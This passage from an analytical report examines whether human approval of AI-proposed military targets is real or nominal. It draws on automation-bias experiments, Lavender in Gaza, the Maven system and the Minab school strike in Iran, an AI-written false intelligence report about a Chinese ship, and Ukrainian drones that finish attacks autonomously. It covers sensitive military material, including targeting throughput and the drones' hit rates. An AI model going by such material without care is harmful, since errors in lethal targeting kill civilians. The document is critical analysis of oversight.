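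| Reviewer | Wrong targets on the list | Wrong strikes | Sound targets refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 5% of errors | 100 | 95 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 100 | 20 | 0 | 92% |
| Refuses one target in ten at random | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Catches every error, with better software | 5 | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |

Approval rates don't show how carefully people review the software's recommendations. When the software is usually right, the worst reviewer and a perfect one can have the same high approval rate. A reviewer who refuses at random can also approve less often than one who catches 80% of the errors.

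A better test is for an army to add files it knows are wrong to the list, without telling the reviewers which ones, and count the share they refuse. It would also have to count the sound targets they refuse, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A reviewer who refuses a tenth of files at random would refuse about a tenth of the planted errors and a tenth of the sound targets, which would show that the refusals don't depend on what the files contain.

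The test has practical difficulties. The planted errors must resemble the software's real mistakes, or reviewers will catch absurd errors and still miss plausible ones. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 40 errors out of 50 may have a true detection rate anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly nine-tenths. In live operations, someone must ensure that a planted file can never lead to a strike. Exercises avoid that danger, but reviewers in them don't face the pressure of war.

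Whether approval is nominal is a separate question from how accurate the software is. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, an army with no reviewer would make ten wrong strikes in 1,000, half as many as the careful reviewer leaves with the worse software. When approval is nominal, an army cannot count the reviewer as a safeguard or claim that a person decided on each strike. It does not follow that nominal approval kills more civilians than some other arrangement would.

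### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have been planting errors in experiments for decades. The usual result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss errors that it does not flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of this kind.

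*Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which she had 80 students carry out a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen while they watched a map and four gauges, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid made 12 planted errors in 100 events, failing to announce an event six times and giving a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

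Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly against 84 for the others, because the aid was usually right. Someone who looked only at the total score would conclude that a person and an aid work well together, and would miss how often the person failed to correct the aid.

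Professional training did not prevent this. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, also described by Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

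In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe the experiment closest in subject to targeting. They told participants they were choosing drone targets and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each round, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know its opinions were random.

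When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The 423 participants in the second reversed theirs 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's agreement was also random, but people who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident. A human reviewer can therefore mistake a machine's agreement for independent confirmation.

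Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants also had only a fleeting memory to check the robot's judgment against, so deferring to a robot that might have seen better was not foolish. But for the same reason, the experiment fairly represents an approver who has no independent information.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI switched after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a little more knowledge and experience and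 16% among those with the most, so a little familiarity with AI seems to make people more deferential to it, while a lot seems to make them less so.

These figures count changes of mind, which are errors only if the advice was wrong. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than chance.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the trials counted, and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts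 that cadets would follow it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. By the researchers' count, both groups were far more likely to pass up correct advice, which happened in about 45% of trials.

This is the best evidence that soldiers may resist automation bias, and it comes from future officers rather than psychology students. The reason for their resistance is less clear. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers allowed for this. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. The researchers think military training helps but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

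The results vary widely, from about one wrong recommendation in twelve among the cadets to about two in three among Skitka's students. The conditions that the argument starts from probably explain part of the difference. Holbrook's participants had no independent information, Skitka's students had it on the screen but were busy steering, and the cadets could see the aircraft and had only one task. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, and none reproduces the conditions of an officer working through hundreds of files during a war while a commander waits for the list.

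*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in military settings published in November 2025, found some evidence of healthy suspicion. Participants often doubted that the robot understood morality, and none of those it advised mentioned following it blindly. But these are participants' own accounts, and the pilots who shut down a working engine also described themselves as more careful than they actually were.

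### The Patriot and other military cases

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame both mistakes by the automated equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and the crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

Americans for Responsible Innovation takes its account of the accidents from John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). In the Tornado case, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then tried to restore human control by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing required a deliberate extra step. Before the second accident, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the order caused the system to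 attack automatically. According to Hawley, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

Before the second accident, the Army had added a human step, but the person who took it did not understand that it amounted to approving an attack. Extra time alone might not have helped. Article 36's requirement that users understand how the technology works would have addressed the problem more directly.

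Human control that is more than nominal can still make things worse. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. The case shows that people with the power to overrule a machine may not use it well, which is a reason to count the correct recommendations they reject.

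In September 2026 CNN reported that during the war with Iran, US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used AI to write the report. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026). Keating calls this automation bias, which is a reasonable guess, but it is not public how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts had always passed over the uncertainty in their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. An officer who checks a proposed target against an intelligence report gains nothing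 if software also produced the report. In this case, though, someone caught the error before the boarding.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of these systems can reply that people exercise control earlier, when commanders write the orders, choose what the software should look for and set the confidence level it must reach before it proposes a target. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that the use of Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

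In a 2013 memorandum, Article 36 discussed weapons that search a small area for the heat of a vehicle's engine and strike the first match. A commander chooses the search area shortly before launch, and the search is brief, so the commander can know a good deal about what is there. The heat of a school bus might still fit the profile, but Article 36 conceded that the commander has real control over the conditions under which that could happen.

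A commander who accepts software with a 10% error rate exercises real control before any strike. That control covers roughly how many wrong strikes there will be, but not whom they will kill. An army can defend the commander's choice, as it can defend the choice to use an unguided shell, but it cannot rely on this defence and also say that an officer judged each target. If the real decisions came earlier, people should ask the same questions about the system as they ask about autonomous weapons, such as how tightly the commander limited the targets, the area and the time. Anyone who makes this defence in effect accepts that the system works as an autonomous weapon, and denies that this is a sufficient reason to object.

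Another reply is that an officer who signs without looking is still responsible for the strike. A military court could punish the officer, and the prospect might make others more careful, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Skitka similarly found that students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The last two findings are correlations, and careful people may simply be more inclined to feel responsible. If so, armies would do better to choose such people as reviewers than to threaten careless ones with punishment.

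An officer with 20 seconds for each file cannot carry out a 20-minute check, however much he or she fears a trial. The only responsible course would be to refuse every target there was no time to examine, but nominal approvers lack the authority to do that freely. Whether it would be fair to punish them is part of the dispute about the responsibility gap, the claim that for some killings nobody can fairly be held responsible.

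The most promising reply is that training and better design can restore scrutiny. Skitka tested this in a second experiment, with 144 students. The most effective remedy was explaining automation bias to people beforehand, which reduced the wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, still more than 40%. It did not reduce the number of events they missed because the aid gave no alert. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen had a significant effect. Adding a second crew member did not help either, although that person also had multiplication problems to work through. These results give armies reason to doubt that a checklist or a second signature would solve the problem.

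Holbrook and colleagues point to a different kind of remedy, making people think before they see the machine's answer or showing it only if they ask. This reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In targeting, an officer would study the house and reach a view before learning what the software had proposed. This might well work, but it would give up most of the speed the software offers.

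Human review also becomes harder as the technology improves. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 sound proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Better software would therefore propose fewer wrong targets, but reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them. Regularly planting errors could counteract this by giving reviewers something to find.

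### A five-second legal minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US Congress require autonomous systems to give a person at least five seconds to decide before carrying out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that have to react at once would be exempt. The group wants attacks to wait for a human decision by default, and full autonomy to be an exception that someone has to justify.

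Anyone with the system's logs can check whether the proposal was followed, which is a great advantage over "meaningful human control". The proposal would also rule out the most extreme cases, in which people have time only to agree. The group says five seconds is necessary for oversight but does not guarantee it. It would also require suppliers to show, before they win a contract, that their systems are reliable and understandable to users.

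The evidence for the number is weak. According to the proposal, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and they gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this tested how quickly drivers grasp the traffic around an automated car. Drivers can see the other cars, but an officer who approves a target may have to work out things that aren't visible at a glance, such as who lives in a building, whether the intelligence is recent and what the blast would do to the house next door. The volunteers had seven or ten seconds for the simpler task of sorting pictures of aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails.

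The proposal's five-second delay also conflicts with its own reasoning. The proposal says that when an attack allows ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless because the operator cannot take in a recommendation and overrule it. It would also exempt urgent defensive systems such as the Patriot, which supplies its main historical evidence. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a five-second delay could let an incoming missile through, but the rule would probably not have applied to the accidents that inspired it.

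A five-second legal minimum is no obstacle to approving a long list of targets prepared in advance. One person could lawfully approve the 1,000 targets in the example in 83 minutes, four times as fast as the reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each. A legal minimum can also become the norm, and an army accused of careless approval could answer that its officers had taken twice as long as the law required.

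A rule based on planted errors would be harder to write, but it would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Congress could require armed forces to show, for each type of system and target, what share of these errors their reviewers catch at their actual working pace, and to slow down or add staff if the share is too low. A few seconds might be enough for some simple targets, such as a warship in open sea, while houses in a city might require the full 20 minutes and the 60 reviewers.

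## Human approval of AI-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran

The evidence about human approval in war is much rougher than the evidence from experiments, with no planted errors and no count of the mistakes that officers caught. Most of it comes from anonymous officers and officials who spoke to journalists, and armed forces dispute some of what they said. But reports from Gaza and Iran describe people approving targets, or preparing to act, based on software output, and what went wrong varied from case to case.

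### Lavender in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024). It reported that the Israeli army had used a targeting program named Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to Common Dreams, the sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets, sometimes dozens in a day.

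According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the army had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

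According to sources cited by Ynet, an army intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's output and concluded that it was 90% accurate, after which the army approved Lavender for extensive use. One intelligence officer said that superiors "were always pressuring us" for more targets. At a 10% error rate, a list of 20,000 names would wrongly include about 2,000 people. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The error rate also depends on whom the unit counted as an operative.

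Checking that a target is male can catch only one kind of mistake, which is Lavender marking a woman. A man Lavender marked because he shared a name with a Hamas fighter would pass, even if the officer spent 20 minutes on the check. An officer who checked only the target's sex would therefore reject few of the wrong targets, unless most of the people wrongly marked were women. So the reported instructions matter more than the reported time.

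The 20-second figure is one officer's account of his or her own habit early in the war, though people often misquote it as an average for the army. An Israeli intelligence officer lent it some support in 2023, telling Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

### The Israeli military's denial

+972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, and the Israeli military (IDF) sent the newspaper a written reply. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which gave analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It also said Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

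The IDF also said in its reply that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the IDF's own orders. The procedures, it said, also require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. The IDF said that it does not strike when that harm would be excessive, and that commanders judge this on the information they have before a strike, not on its results. It said that its policy on who is a lawful target had not changed during the war, and it rejected outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

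Most of the IDF's reply describes what the rules require, whereas +972's sources described what officers did. Both accounts could be accurate, because an army can order its analysts to examine every target independently while some of them spend only 20 seconds on each. That would clearly be nominal approval. The directives are therefore weak evidence against the officers' account. The IDF did not say how long analysts took or how many names they refused, which would have been stronger evidence.

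The accounts contradict each other on two points. The officers said the software itself marked people as suspects, and that the army had given general permission to act on its lists. The IDF denied having software of that kind and said it assesses each strike individually. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right, because the officers were anonymous and may each have seen only part of the process, while the IDF had an obvious interest in denying the story.

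*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, nevertheless finds the accounts partly consistent, and says the ethical and legal issue is what happens after the machine's initial analysis. This seems right. Whether Lavender is an AI system or a database matters less than it might appear, because an officer can approve a target from either without checking it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged almost nine months into the war that the evidence pointed to speed rather than accuracy as the purpose of the tools. It added that outsiders could not fully assess the reports unless the IDF gave full access to its systems. The public still has only testimony from one side and a description of procedures from the other.

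### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States has been more open about using AI to select targets. In its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on a program called the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The data company Palantir now builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, the image-recognition programme that Google left in 2018.

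*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how Maven works. The system puts intelligence from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. After a user picks a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result. A large language model, which was still Anthropic's Claude during the strikes on Iran, lets users ask questions in ordinary English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

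Maven is a decision-support system, because a person selects the target and orders the strike. But it brings most of the kill chain into a single program, which saves much labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026).

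American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Manson thinks the process behind those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. CSIS disagrees and says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. But its figures cover speed and staffing, and a targeting cell could improve on both while making more mistakes.

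Dividing the day by the number of targets gives a minute or so for each, but this is a poor measure of human attention. Many people work on targets at the same time, and they may have finished most of the work before the war. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States keeps lists of fixed sites such as bases, which intelligence staff have compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. An officer might have spent days on a site in 2015 and a few minutes confirming it in 2026. The number of targets shows that the campaign was very fast, but it does not show how many of them the software had proposed or that human approval was nominal.

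### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died. A later Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 children died. According to Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, President Trump at first blamed Iran based on an early intelligence assessment that officials almost immediately dismissed. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible.

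The school was next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the two inside one compound. Pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target database did not reflect the change. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, according to a person familiar with the preliminary findings, Central Command took its coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

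Many people suspected AI of causing the strike on the school, partly because the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was in the news. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said analysts had missed small changes in the satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

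In July, CNN's sources added that the platform on which staff develop targets had carried alerts that the intelligence was years old, and that senior officials had received messages saying it "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Commanders went ahead anyway. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but nobody had transferred its findings to the database.

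An intelligence analyst had also given a warning in a note, but investigators found that the military had missed it, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In a letter to the secretary of defense, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the military had not taken the school off its list of targets, although American intelligence had warned years earlier that it did not belong there.

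The most recent account gives AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays these findings under a headline that mentions only AI. The findings do not necessarily conflict with what Albergotti's sources said in March. People may have put the school on the list years ago, and their successors may then have relied on software for checks that analysts used to do by hand.

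### Outdated data and hurried review

Outdated data and hurried review are different causes and call for different remedies. The school was on the list because the data was outdated. A patient reviewer with only the old file would probably have approved the target, because the file described a military compound and nothing in it suggested otherwise. More review time, or a legal minimum of five seconds, would not have helped, because the reviewer would still have lacked the information that real control requires.

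The error went uncorrected because of haste. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders could have avoided hitting the school by acting on a general warning that the data was stale, even without knowing the school was there. A fresh look at the site would very likely have revealed a fence, a new entrance and a school. Senior commanders, not a junior officer, chose to skip a check that their own system had prompted them to make. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old intelligence was a legal failing because it shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

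At Minab the alerts were right and people overrode them, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. The crew of the Vincennes similarly rejected a correct identification in 1988. The review's finding of overreliance on AI may point to automation bias at another stage. But on the present evidence, the approval failed because the reviewers had bad information and their superiors were in a hurry, and both could have happened without AI. Faster targeting may still have made matters worse, because a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day needs a long target list on the first morning, and the quickest way to fill it is with old entries.

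The Pentagon has not publicly accepted any of this. An official told CNN in July that the investigation was continuing. Another said it was delayed by the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted findings in April, and Central Command had kept them. The Pentagon had also not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a major strike, although one official said the investigation was meant to replace it. Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

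### Changes to Maven since the strike

On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo also moved oversight of Maven to the department's chief digital and AI office. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating attacks. These changes will spread the software further, but they do not alter what a reviewer must check before approving a target.

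Maven's language model is changing too, because the Pentagon has been moving its classified work off Claude. CSIS notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but it is unclear which of them Maven will use. A new model may be better, but it will make different mistakes, and reviewers who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong will have to learn where the new model does.

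The Decoder reports that the Pentagon expects AI to close the gaps that the investigation exposed, which included systems that did not exchange data. If the surveillance tool's findings had reached the target database, the entry for Minab might have been correct before the war began. But connecting the systems would not have stopped commanders from ignoring an alert. To prevent that, the Pentagon could block a strike on any target with an expired file until a named person had checked it again, although this would slow the process and speed is what makes Maven attractive.

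### The Chinese ship

CNN reported in September that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapon. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary, finished work.

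Armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One source said the report had "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the command responsible did not answer CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with what the sources said.

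People caught this error, so defenders of human oversight can fairly count the case in their favour. The officials went back to the intelligence itself instead of rereading the analyst's summary, they had enough time, and somebody had the authority to stop the operation, all of which real control requires. The earlier human checks worked much less well. The analyst believed the chatbot, and the report then passed through the military until it had set an armed operation in motion.

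Every target is unlikely to get the same care. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a conflict with a nuclear power, which gives officials a strong reason to double-check. One building on a list of 1,000 does not attract that kind of attention. There is also a selection effect, because errors caught in time can become news, while a similar error about an obscure warehouse might never be discovered. CNN found that different parts of the military follow different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output, so whether anyone looks at the original sources may depend on which office receives the report.

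### Where approval was nominal, and what could prove it

Lavender is the strongest case for the claim that human approval has become nominal. If the officers' account is accurate, the software chose whom to target in some strikes early in the war, and the officer's approval changed almost nothing. Those strikes would have been autonomous in effect, although an officer and a pilot still carried them out. The account comes from a few anonymous witnesses, and its strongest detail, the 20-second check, comes from only one of them. It is credible enough to take seriously but does not establish how the whole army worked.

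Minab suggests a different conclusion, that an old database can make human approval empty as easily as a new algorithm can. Approval failed there too, and reviewers may have had no means of spotting the error, which would make their approval nominal. But by most accounts people had put the school on the list, so the case does not show a machine deciding whom to kill. Approval worked in the case of the ship, though late and possibly by luck. Maven's first day is not evidence either way until the Pentagon says how its officers reviewed the targets.

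Armed forces probably hold most of the records that would settle these questions.

| Case | Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Logs of which files officers opened, for how long, and which names they refused | Whether they looked at anything beyond the software's output |
| Lavender | The sampling study behind the 90% figure | Who counted as an operative, and which kinds of error were common |
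| Maven's first day | The origin of each target, the date of its approval and any change at the final review | How many targets AI proposed, and whether people reviewed them in a hurry |
| Minab | The investigation's findings, the history of the target file and the log of alerts | Who set the warnings aside, and what part AI played |
| Chinese ship | The chatbot queries and the messages of the officials who stopped the boarding | Whether a routine check or a lucky doubt caught the error |

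Logs of time spent would be the easiest of these to obtain, but also the easiest to misread, since an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without learning anything from it. The records of refused targets would be more useful if investigators compared them with what the army learned afterwards. They could take a sample of the people whom Lavender marked, establish independently which of them were not fighters, and count how many of those an officer had removed from the list before a strike. If officers had removed almost none, their approval was nominal, regardless of what the directives required.

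## Drones that finish an attack without an operator

In Gaza and Iran, a person at least had to approve each target. In Ukraine, the pilot of an attack drone often loses contact with it before it hits anything, and software increasingly flies the last part of the route. Whether that makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on what the pilot had chosen before losing contact.

### Why operators drop out

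Jamming is the main reason for using drones that can finish an attack without an operator. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both broadcast radio noise that drowns out the signal between a pilot and a drone. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, joined a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and left six months later "a bit disillusioned" with how easily jamming could throw the drones off course. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian jammers disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and that hills or buildings can block the signal even without jamming. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

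Pilots are also scarce. A piloted drone occupies a trained person for the whole flight, so an army with 100 pilots can attack with at most 100 drones at once, however many it buys. Russia's army is much larger than Ukraine's, and Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines. Automatic guidance also shortens training, and soldiers can learn to use a drone equipped with it in half an hour to a day.

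Speed also matters. A drone that finds a lorry and waits for an officer's approval may lose it behind a building, and an army that waits will miss more targets than an enemy that doesn't. This argument is plausible, but there is less battlefield evidence for it than for the problem of jamming, which pilots describe from experience.

Jamming is a better reason to let software fly the final approach than to let it choose the target. Portable Russian jammers cover only 200 to 300 metres around whatever they protect, so a pilot can often pick the target before the drone gets that close. A pilot can't do this if jamming covers the whole region or the target is beyond radio range. One soldier who launches fifty drones also can't watch every video feed and pick a target for each drone. Long-range attacks and the shortage of pilots are therefore stronger reasons than local jamming for letting software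 choose.

### Who picks the object

A person and a drone can share the choice of target in three ways.

- **Following a chosen object.** A pilot picks a particular lorry on the screen, and the drone pursues that lorry. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous.
- **Choosing within limits.** A person sets a place or a type of target, such as the fuel tanks at one depot, and the drone picks the tank. This is an autonomous weapon, like the Harpy.
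- **Searching freely.** A person launches the drone with only loose limits, and it hunts over a wide area for anything it recognises as hostile. This is also an autonomous weapon, and its user knows very little about what it will hit.

Even a drone that only follows a chosen object takes some control away from the pilot. According to CSIS, such drones recognise targets in combat from an average of about a kilometre away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 36 seconds. With the link down, nobody could call off the attack if a bus pulled up beside the target lorry during that time. However, a person still chose the lorry while able to see it.

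### Drones that follow the pilot's choice

For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Joanna Kakissis watched a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, test one of these drones outside Kyiv. A pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving and selected the car as the target. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the controls and it flew itself to the car. On the battlefield it would carry explosives, and software would control roughly the last 500 metres of the flight.

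Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model. Its maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that such drones are not killer robots, and the head of the test team said that humans select the target. Under the usual definitions, they are right about the drone in the test. But Azhnyuk also said that the same simple image-recognition tools can let a drone "choose a target autonomously". An army that already has drones with cameras and onboard computers may therefore need little more than new software and new orders to let them choose their own targets.

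This kind of guidance has spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Axe reports that short-range drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. In the spring of 2026, longer-range drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. Ukrainian factories make millions of short-range drones and tens of thousands of longer-range ones each year, though not all have AI guidance.

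Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure includes all drones, even those that people steer all the way to the target, so it does not show how often software finishes the attack or how often it chooses the target.

The reported hit rates explain why armies want the software. CSIS's figures, which come from its interviews, compare as follows.

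| Who flies the last stretch | Missions that succeed | Drones needed per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Most pilots of small, cheap drones | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Its figures roughly match another CSIS finding, that one or two drones with this software can often do what used to take eight or nine.

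These numbers probably overstate how much the software helps. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officers, who want more of these drones, and manufacturers, who sell them. Units that received the software may also have had better drones or easier targets. CSIS says the software makes success three to four times more likely, which is true if piloted drones succeed 20% of the time. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times. Still, an army short of pilots has few experts, and it has to compare the software with the pilots it has.

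The hit rates also measure how often a drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of its target, so an 80% success rate does not mean that software could pick the right target 80% of the time. Measuring that would require counting how often the software mistook a civilian van for a military one.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

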